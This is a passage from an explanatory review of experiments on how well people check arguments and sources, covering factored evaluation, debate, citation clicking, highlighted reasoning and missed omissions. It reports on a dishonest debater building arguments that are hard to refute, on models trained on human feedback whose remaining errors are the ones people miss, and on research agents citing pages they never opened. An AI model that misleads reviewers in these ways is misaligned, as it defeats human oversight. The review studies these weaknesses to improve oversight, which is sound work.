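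Isolation explains less well why the judge missed the gap in the claim about the film banned in China. The judge at the top of the tree could see both the root claim, about the spread of the film's *political statement*, and the subclaim, about the spread of the *film*. The judge could have found the missing link by comparing the two closely, though only the full review could show what had really excited Ebert. A person reading the whole tree would have seen the same subclaims and might well have missed the same gap.

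Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in plain words, such as "nothing here shows he was glad about the politics". It also proposed breaking complex steps into simpler ones, which would make the trees larger. It had tested neither idea when it published.

Many of the true claims failed because a critic can convey an opinion without stating it. One review describes a film about a woman who silently puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but hardly any of its sentences are favourable on their own, so a tree builder has few short quotations to support the claim "the reviewer liked the film".

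The experts who built the trees also made mistakes, which contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections. The scoring depended only on whether the root claim was true, so a judge who correctly rejected a bad argument for a true claim was counted as wrong. The 58% rejection rate for true claims therefore probably overstates how often judges rejected sound arguments. The scoring also ignored which step a judge objected to, so it didn't measure whether judges could locate errors.

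### The missing comparisons

The experiment cannot show that judging steps separately works better than reading the whole argument, because no judge read the whole argument. Judges at depth 0 saw a claim about a review they had never read, with no evidence, so beating them shows only that evidence helps. A fair comparison would need one group of judges to read the complete claim tree. Another group could read the complete review, which at 5,000 characters takes a few minutes and might be quicker than collecting 32 separate judgments. Reading the review would defeat the purpose in practice, since the method is for material too long for one person to read, but it would show how much accuracy is lost when judges see each step alone.

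The experiment also did not show that depth 2 works better than depth 1. By the fitted figures, the method got 34 of 49 trees right at depth 2 (69%) and 33 of 51 at depth 1 (65%), and with about 50 trees the margin of error is around 14 percentage points. The judge at the top of a depth-2 tree could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims, twice the supporting text that a depth-1 judge saw. Ought says that the two depths were not shown to differ. This gap matters because the case for factored evaluation depends on deeper trees being able to support claims that shallow ones can't.

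The trees weren't a representative sample of arguments, because they were written by Ought employees who knew the aim of the study and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many judges also assessed several steps of the same tree, so they weren't fully isolated from the rest of the argument. The researchers tried to prevent this and discarded judgments from people who reported it.

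### Later experiments with limited context

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results to AI alignment researchers. In the only comment, Wei Dai wrote that he found the experiments not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, partly answers his question. When an experiment failed, the staff could not tell whether the problem was factoring or their choice of task, and their findings "seemed brittle". By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that breaks questions about scientific papers into smaller ones.

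Other groups have since limited what human judges can read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with a passage, along with snippets from it and arguments for competing answers, but the arguments did not help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

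Later results are more encouraging. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which skilled university debaters argued about stories that the judges had not read. Judges did significantly better after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper also presents a rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on related subtopics as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value is 1.0, so this result gives no real evidence of a gain.

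These studies test whether an opponent helps a poorly informed judge, and the second expert in Ought's trees was an opponent of a sort. But every judge in the studies could follow the whole exchange, so they don't settle whether factored evaluation, in which each judge sees a single step, works. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reported that its researchers knew of no public test in which any such protocol with human judges had beaten simply letting people question a leading AI model.

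### From human-written to AI-written arguments

People wrote all of Ought's claim trees, so its rates do not apply directly to arguments by AI systems. Judges of AI arguments would probably still lose context in the same way, because a judge who sees only "slumming brats" has the same information whether a person or a model chose the quotation.

AI errors may differ from those of Ought's experts, who knew which of their claims were false and supported them anyway, unlike an AI system making an ordinary mistake. But every claim tree came with rebuttals from someone who had read the review, help that users of AI systems often lack. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human feedback rewards a model for work that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be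 the ones people miss. If so, a model could produce something like Ought's misleading quotations without any intention to deceive.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that AI-written arguments can fail as a whole even when every step is sound. In the study, people annotated 2,598 answers that three fairly small open models gave to questions that require combining several facts. In 313 answers, the reasoning did not address the question or did not establish the answer given. In 145 of those (46%), the evidence and the earlier steps supported every step.

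One question was which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly identified the director of *Moonstruck* as Norman Jewison, born in 1926, and the director of *Please Give* as Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

In 69 of the 145 cases, the reasoning established the right answer but the model gave another, as it did here. In 51, the model pursued something other than what the question asked, and in the other 25 the reasoning stopped short. In a claim tree, one judge has to decide whether the subclaims support the final answer, and that judge could catch the *Please Give* error. No judge checks whether the reasoning addresses the right question. Ought didn't need that check because its root claim was the claim being evaluated, but for an AI system's answer somebody would also have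 to compare the conclusion with what the user asked. The annotators in this study could see the evidence and all the earlier steps, so the study shows how often such failures occurred in these models but not how often isolated judges would catch them.

### Whether hard judgments divide into easy ones

A more basic dispute is whether people can divide difficult thinking into small, separate pieces at all. Sceptics point to ordinary companies. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would probably write a better contract than the two of them together. Engineers on a ten-person project constantly explain their work to one another, because the best fix for a faulty laser may be a change to the software, and only someone who understands both would notice. If a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, perhaps nobody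 would understand both. The whole approach may fail if a complex argument depends on even one judgment that cannot be divided.

A relay experiment in late 2018 gives the sceptics some support. Each of 103 volunteer programmers had ten minutes to work on a mathematical problem before passing the notes and code to the next person. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found. But the programmers had little practice, and the organisers did not rigorously compare them with people working alone, so the experiment shows that relay work is difficult but not how much worse it is than working alone.

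Optimists reply that production lines and large firms exist, so a lot of work can clearly be divided. They add that copies of an AI system would not compete for promotion or credit, and that a good procedure, once designed, would work for every copy. Sceptics answer that most people in a bureaucracy already mean well, but they can still pass a mistake up the hierarchy because each of them finds it convincing.

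Much of this dispute is about doing work in pieces, and checking it is easier. Ought switched from doing to checking partly for this reason, noting that it is easier to check a completed Sudoku than to solve one. The AI system that writes a decomposed argument can see everything and does the dividing, so only the reviewers have a restricted view. They mostly avoid the relay runners' main trouble, which was working out what earlier people had been doing. The laser problem remains, because a reviewer still can't notice that something elsewhere changes the meaning of the step in front of them.

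In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a different difficulty, which they met in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where. The judge had no good way to tell it from an honest argument. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody knows what they are. A debater who claims it has none picks a suitable number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

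In a long argument of this kind, nearly every step is correct, so spot checks will usually find nothing. This problem could not appear in Ought's trees, because they had about four steps and judges looked at all of them. It would matter much more if people spot-checked complex arguments by experts, as Ought hopes they one day could.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing a judgment helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call it an open question how often this holds in AI alignment research, and the answer surely varies with the subject. It plausibly holds in an example from Ought. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, Elicit can check a particular paragraph for a statement that there was a placebo, and a reader can settle that from the paragraph alone. Bowkis and colleagues give the harder example of judging how much researchers can learn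 from an experiment on one AI model about whether its successor is secretly pursuing goals of its own. That is already a single step in a larger argument, and experts who had read everything might still disagree about it.

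## Checking a premise against its source

People who read an AI system's answer can usually look up its sources, because many answers now come with links, whereas a judge who sees only the words "slumming brats" cannot look up the review they came from. To check a premise, a reviewer opens the source, finds the passage that the premise depends on and compares the two. The reviewer also reads the surrounding text for anything that changes the passage's meaning, such as the row label showing that an accident figure was for a district, not a junction.

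Checking a premise against its source can fail because the reviewer never opens the link, the passage is real but doesn't support the premise, or the source itself is wrong. Sometimes the reviewer has no source to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots, notes that an answer can mention an official report without showing any of it. A user who then asks for confirmation gets it from the same system that made the claim.

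### How often people open sources

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of their visits to such pages, as Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The researchers tracked at most three sources per summary, so they may have missed a few clicks. Most people searching also have no particular reason to check the answer.

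But people rarely click on references even when their task is to judge the answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, at a rate of about 12%, and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the rates were low for all nine.

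The way citations are displayed has some effect on how often people follow them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that showed each of them about 26 citations. They clicked on the citation markers between 0.8 and 4.0 times on average, depending on the design. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), people who used an ordinary tool for cited answers opened a median of two source papers, and they opened more when the citations unfolded inside the answer.

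Checking every citation in a report would take a long time. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) counted about 75 citations in a typical report by Asta, an AI research assistant. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people took about 46 seconds to check one answer against a short article. At that speed, checking one Asta report would take nearly an hour, and scientific papers are harder to read than the articles in that experiment.

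AI systems often don't open the pages either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured what share of the links in a research agent's report the agent had opened. It was 9–19% for Luna and 16–30% for Sol, two agents that use OpenAI's search tool, and below 4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents mostly worked from the text in their search results, which may well contain the right passage, so these figures don't show that the claims are wrong. But an agent that has seen only an excerpt can't know whether the rest of the page changes its meaning, and if the reader doesn't open the page either, nobody has checked the excerpt against the full page.

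### Whether the source supports the premise, and whether it is right

Chatbots without web access used to invent many of their references. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references from four older models, including GPT-4o, and looked them up in two publication databases. They could confirm the existence of no more than 47.5% of any model's references. A reviewer can catch an invented reference by trying to open it. Systems that search before they answer seem to invent far fewer references (Asta's reports had only a few broken links), so the reviewer's main job is now to compare the claim with a real page.

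It is hard to say how often such pages fail to support the claim, because automatic checkers disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that summarises forum comments. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other for 11.0%. Both rejected the same 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The true rate could be anywhere between those last two figures, or outside them if both checkers make the same mistakes. Both found that claims about finance were the most often unsupported. These figures are for one product, and a research assistant that cites papers could do better or worse.

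A premise can also match its source and still be false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a detector of AI-written text classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But if the page repeats an error that the answering model also makes, checking the premise against the page will make the reviewer more confident in a false premise.

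Ouyang and Narechania rated the accuracy of 1,517 references from July 2025 from 1 to 4, giving a 1 to any that did not exist. ChatGPT's references averaged 3.3 and those of Qwen, a Chinese model, 2.3. The students were about as satisfied with Qwen's answers as with the others. To catch a bad source, they would have needed a second source or some knowledge of the subject. Most experiments on source checking avoid this problem by using sources that are correct or are treated as correct for the task.

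### Links to exact figures

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that probably gives the most precise link between a premise and its source. When a model uses SymGen to summarise a basketball game, it writes a reference to a field in the game's statistics in place of a player's score, and a program fills in the value. A reader who hovers over the number sees a description of the field and the matching table cell highlighted.

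Finding the right cell without such a link is hard because the tables had 644 fields on average and many cells held the same number. When the researchers used a simple program that linked every matching number, under half of its links were right in context, compared with more than 99% of SymGen's.

To test whether the links help people, the researchers planted errors in five summaries. They replaced a reference with one to a different field whose value was within 2 of the correct one. In a practice example, the text said that Stephen Curry scored 38 points, when he had scored 37. Hovering over "38" showed that it came from the table's entry for his team's three-point shooting percentage.

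Sixty people then judged four summaries each, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. Participants had three practice rounds and earned extra for correct answers. With links, they took 1.98 minutes per summary, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without, and were slightly more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. The likely reason is that people who intend to check every number will do so with or without links. One participant said, "I could still compare the data without annotations", only more slowly.

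Each participant saw only about one flawed summary of each kind, so each detection rate is based on roughly 60 judgments and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The links could have helped or hurt detection slightly without the difference showing up in the results.

### Highlighted facts

Highlighting is a looser kind of link. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), had models repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then write a solution with matching tags. Readers see the tags as colours. The source is the question itself, either an arithmetic problem or a passage of text with a question about it.

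The researchers picked 60 right and 60 wrong solutions and made a second copy of each without the highlights. They gave 63 students ten solutions each, all with highlights or all without, and asked whether each answer was correct. The students had two minutes per solution and no scratch paper. The last two columns give the sensitivity *d*′ and the criterion *c*, calculated from the published rates.

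| | Time per solution | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 s | 78.8% | 72.2% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| With highlights | 47 s | 84.5% | 54.8% | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The highlights made students about a quarter faster, more trusting, and probably a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 150 judgments, so the 17-point drop in errors caught is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point rise in right answers accepted could be.

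The scoring may exaggerate the drop. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as rejected, reasonably assuming that someone who can't verify an answer shouldn't accept it. But the students without highlights were slower, so they presumably ran out of time more often, and some of the errors they were credited with catching may have been time-outs.

The coloured highlights did not expose the errors in the wrong answers that fooled students. One passage described an American football game in which a kicker scored field goals from 46, 19 and 37 yards in the last quarter. The model highlighted the first two, missed the third and answered "two". Its highlights could not reveal the omission because the model had chosen them itself. In another solution, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A student could check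 against the question that 17 and 241 were the right numbers, but would have to redo the multiplication to find the mistake.

### When highlights raise overall accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half the time, so the gain on right answers could outweigh the loss on wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right. A reviewer's overall accuracy is then:

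With highlights: 0.8448*p* + 0.5483(1 − *p*)

Without highlights: 0.7882*p* + 0.7221(1 − *p*)

Highlights gain 0.0566 on each right answer and lose 0.1738 on each wrong one. They come out ahead when 0.0566*p* is greater than 0.1738(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 0.1738 / (0.1738 + 0.0566) ≈ 0.754

So highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. More wrong answers get through even then:

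| Model's answers that are right | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Errors missed per 1,000 answers, without | Errors missed per 1,000 answers, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 68 | 111 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 14 | 23 |

By these figures, reviewers are most accurate overall with highlighted solutions only when the model is right about 75% to 78% of the time. Below that range they do better without highlights, and above it they do better by accepting every solution unread, unless a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

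If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, highlights are worthwhile only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than about 3.07*k*. With *k* = 10, the model must be right more than about 97% of the time.

The break-even point is also less precise than it looks. If the true gain on right answers were 2 points instead of 5.7, the break-even point would move from 75% to about 90%. The calculation also assumes that people catch the same share of errors no matter how rare errors are.

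Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise verification accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. Part of that gain comes from the models answering more questions correctly when they had to tag the facts, since reviewers are more accurate on correct answers.

### Clickable sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links to real web pages in a preregistered experiment. The 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Theta was right half the time, though nobody told the participants this. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Participants could open the sources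 but had to agree not to search for themselves.

| What people saw | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions with misleading answers. Explanations raised agreement in both columns. Without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one. Relative to their effect on right answers, sources cut the odds of agreeing with a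 wrong answer by more than half (a factor of 0.44, *p* = .002).

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source on 26% of the questions that offered any. They spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they did and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no sources.

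People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Their 37.0% is also rather low, given that the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. They still accepted the wrong answer nearly two times in three, perhaps because they opened only one of three pages or failed to find the passage.

Sources also affected people who didn't read them. Some participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they went against Theta because there were no sources. Judging answers by whether they had sources worked tolerably here because the sources were good, but it would fail with a system that attaches links to everything.

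One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reviewer could confirm both figures against their sources and still accept the claim, though 213 million is only about half of 430 million. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when the wrong explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it was consistent.

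### Passages or an AI's account of them

Instead of a link, a reviewer can get the relevant passages or an AI's account of whether those passages support the claim. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other people, half of them true. Each group had 16 participants, who each judged 20 claims with no time limit. ChatGPT's explanations, based on the same passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

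| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Across all the claims, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, and they were more than twice as fast with the explanations. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

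Giving people the passages as well did not clearly fix this. They took as long as people who had only the passages, so they probably read them, but their accuracy on these claims was 43%, compared with 54% for people with passages alone. Each figure is based on only about 70 judgments, so the difference could be chance. Also, for nearly one claim in five, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence.

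Irons and colleagues found much the same with a newer model and more people. They had an AI system extract facts from three articles about endangered animals and made 30% of the answers wrong. Three groups of 54 people checked the answers, one against the full article, one against three retrieved paragraphs and one against an AI explanation. The share of errors each group caught can be calculated from the published figures as (*q* − *a* + 0.3) / 0.6, where *q* is accuracy and *a* is the share of answers accepted.

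| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught (approx.) | Right answers rejected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The three accuracy figures do not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the detection rates differ by a factor of two. Anyone who compared only accuracy and time would choose the explanation and then miss most of the errors.

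Some of these errors were obvious, such as a wrong answer that put a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. A model free to disagree might have helped people more.

The three paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, though the difference between it and the three paragraphs was not statistically clear. This makes sense because three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary should mention.

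### Why links help in some studies and not in others

The results differ partly because the comparison groups had different evidence. In the experiments by Kim and Si, people without sources or passages had only the AI's own words, so any benefit came from having evidence at all. In the SymGen and highlighting experiments, everyone had the full table or the full question, and the links only showed people where to look. In both of those experiments, the links reduced the time people took by 20–25% but did not improve detection.

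The two kinds of link also expose different errors. SymGen's planted errors were all mismatches between a number and its label, which hovering reveals. A highlight shows only that a phrase in the solution also appears in the question. It won't reveal a fact the model failed to use or a sum it got wrong, and many of the errors in the highlighting experiment were of these kinds.

Highlights can mislead even when they are accurate. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided whether to cite sentences from AI-written answers as they stood, with the full source beside each answer. For some sentences, the source contained both supporting and contradicting text, so the right decision was not to cite them. People made that decision 27.9% of the time with no highlights and 23.4% of the time when clicking a sentence highlighted only the supporting text in green. The rate rose to 51.9% when clicking also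 highlighted the contradicting text in red. The first two figures are too close to show that one-sided highlights do harm, but the highlights clearly didn't help. Readers may assume the green text is all the relevant text and stop reading. People made these highlights by hand, so an AI system that has to find the contradictions itself would probably help less.

The order of the evidence may also matter. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared evidence ranked by usefulness with a selected set of sentences. People reached the right verdict on 94% of claims with the ranked evidence and 74% with the selected set. They also read fewer sentences with the ranked evidence (2.5 against 3.9).

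Readers see a coloured highlight without any effort, and a student can easily take it as a sign that somebody has matched the facts. A link is of little use for checking until the reader follows it, but it then leads to text that the answering model didn't write. This difference could explain why sources lowered trust in wrong answers in Kim's experiment while highlights raised it in Nguyen's. No experiment has compared the two on the same material, so the explanation remains a guess.

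Instructions probably matter at least as much as design. People clicked a source on about 1% of visits when they were browsing, and on 26% of questions in Kim's experiment, where they had to give their own answer. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while working through similar questions, the rate was 64%. SymGen's participants knew that there were errors to find, had practised finding them and earned money for getting it right. These studies differ in many other ways, so the rise from 1% to 64% does not measure the effect of instructions.

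Whether reviewers open the source affects how to read a detection rate. Irons and colleagues discarded articles for which people had barely opened the supporting material, so their 74% detection rate applies to reviewers who look at the source. If only 26% of reviewers opened the source, as in Kim's experiment, and they caught 74% of the errors, reading the source would expose about 19% of all errors. The rest would go undetected unless someone doubted the claim without looking at the source.

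## Checking that a step follows and that nothing is missing

Even if every premise matches its source, the conclusion can be false because a step doesn't follow or the argument leaves something out. Judging a written step is a different task from noticing an omission, such as the missing traffic figures in the junction example. People find omissions much harder to catch than visible errors, and even trained people often disagree about whether a visible step is wrong.

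### How far trained people agree about a step

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label every step of 1,226 AI-written answers to general-knowledge and estimation questions. The dataset, REVEAL, is meant for testing automatic checkers, but it also shows how often careful people agree. Thirteen annotators did nearly all the labelling, after three pilot rounds. Five people judged each step and wrote down their reasons.

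The annotators judged source support and logic in separate tasks, because concentrating on one can interfere with the other. For source support, they compared a single step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. For logic, they read the whole answer, assumed its outside facts were true, and decided whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. One example gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is correct even though the Texas figure is wrong.

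The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 for source support and 0.46 for logic. About one inference in eight was wrong. For a simple right-or-wrong judgment at that rate, an alpha of 0.46 means that when one annotator marks a step as wrong, the chance that a second does too is about

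0.125 + 0.46 × 0.875 ≈ 0.53

Two trained people who can see the whole answer would agree only about half the time on which steps are wrong. A study that scores reviewers against one expert's labels will therefore count some defensible judgments as mistakes.

In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Of the 52 steps like this, some of which had several problems, 42% involved a problem with a calculation or unit, 31% had an unclear reference or standard, and 29% came after an earlier invalid step, which makes it hard to say what "follows" means. More careful reviewers would not settle all of these cases, because a reader who can't tell what a word refers to can't judge what follows from it.

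### When a step is missing

REVEAL has no label for an absent step. A gap shows up only if an annotator notices that the next step doesn't follow. *Critical or Compliant?* compared missing steps directly with errors that readers can see. Its researchers took 400 scenes, each a picture and a short description, from a benchmark that labels the behaviour as morally acceptable or unacceptable. They used the model GPT-4V to write step-by-step reasoning for each scene, half of it leading to the benchmark's verdict and half to the opposite one. They left some of the reasoning clean and planted one error in the rest:

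- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Each of 800 crowd workers then read one complete piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. This is whole-answer review, so nobody missed an error because the rest of the argument was hidden. The table gives the share of people who reported an error:

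| | All | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict contradicted the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions but well under half of the omissions. Calculated with the overall false-alarm rate of 15.5%, sensitivity (*d*′) is about 0.7 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions. Each figure in the first column has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points, so the gap between omissions and the other two types is far too large to be chance.

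### Agreeing with the verdict

People reported errors more often when the verdict was wrong according to the benchmark. Reports rose by 17 points for omissions and 27 points for contradictions and inventions, but also by 23 points for reasoning with no errors. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from people being more willing to report an error when they disliked the verdict, rather than from more careful reading.

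Some of those complaints about clean reasoning may have been justified. If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, so when clean reasoning leads to a wrong verdict, either the researchers missed a flaw or the benchmark's label is open to dispute. The 4% in the middle column is probably a better estimate of how often people reject sound reasoning, though it comes from only about 100 people.

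After the question about errors, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. Those who had missed a planted error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 for clean reasoning. Those who had reported an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. This correlation can't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully, and the paper doesn't claim this. But the researchers chose which verdict each person saw, so the table is good evidence that the verdict itself affects whether people report errors.

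Reviewers are therefore most likely to miss a flaw in an argument whose conclusion they expect. When the verdict matched the benchmark, nearly half of the readers missed even contradictions.

### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" and "seems" for "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged, 47.0% of neutral and 40.5% of confident reasoning, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These figures appear to include reasoning without errors, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed reasoning, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some errors. The effect was largest for omissions, perhaps because a reader who only suspects a gap can't point to anything in the text that contradicts the confident wording.

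### How far to trust the omission figure

The 39.4% figure could understate how well people notice gaps. Participants answered one yes-or-no question about "a factual or logical error", and many people might not count a missing premise as either. In ordinary speech, people leave out premises that are too obvious to mention, so a reader who can fill in the missing sentence has some reason to answer no. In moral questions, it is also often debatable whether a premise is needed.

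In other ways the figure could be too high. The question didn't ask where the error was, so some people probably said yes because they objected to a sentence that was fine. The omissions were also fairly easy to notice, because the researchers had cut a sentence out of a complete argument, which left a gap between the sentences around it. An argument written without the relevant evidence in the first place wouldn't have that gap.

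The participants were US crowd workers who each saw one item, with no practice and no way to look anything up. They spent a median of 6.8 minutes on the whole task. Specialists reviewing arguments in their own field could well do better. But Ought's judges, who worked on text and saw single steps, also often overlooked missing evidence, so the difficulty isn't limited to moral scenes.

*Critical or Compliant?* also reports that omissions are the most common error in model reasoning that experimenters haven't edited, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning of six models on 200 scenes, and the paper puts omissions at 56–68% of it. A follow-up found errors in only 19–26% of GPT-5.2's own reasoning, so the first figure is probably omissions' share of the errors, not of all the reasoning. The instructions used for this classification also led an AI judge to flag 20%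 of clean reasoning, so some of the omissions may not be real. However, two annotators agreed with 92% of the classifications they checked. Omissions may well be the most common error in this material, but it's unclear how often they occur.

### Why people overlook what is absent

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice when they are missing half the arguments. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Everyone else read only one side's three arguments and the neutral fact.

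People who read only one side of the story rated their information as just as adequate as the control group rated theirs. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. About 88% of those who read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who read the case against. When some of them then read the other side, which they had not been told was missing, they took it into account, and their recommendations moved back to roughly the control group's level.

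None of these people had the job of looking for gaps, so reviewers might be more alert. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on shoppers, who tend to judge a product as if its description were complete. They notice missing details more often if they know the type of product well or if someone draws their attention to what is missing. An expert already knows what a good description should contain and can check the text against that. The same probably applies to arguments. A traffic engineer would ask about traffic volumes unprompted, but a councillor might not.

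### Who readers think wrote the argument

Irrelevant things other than verdict and tone also affect how people judge reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Everyone rated comments from the same pool, but each person saw one of four author labels, or none.

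| Author label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
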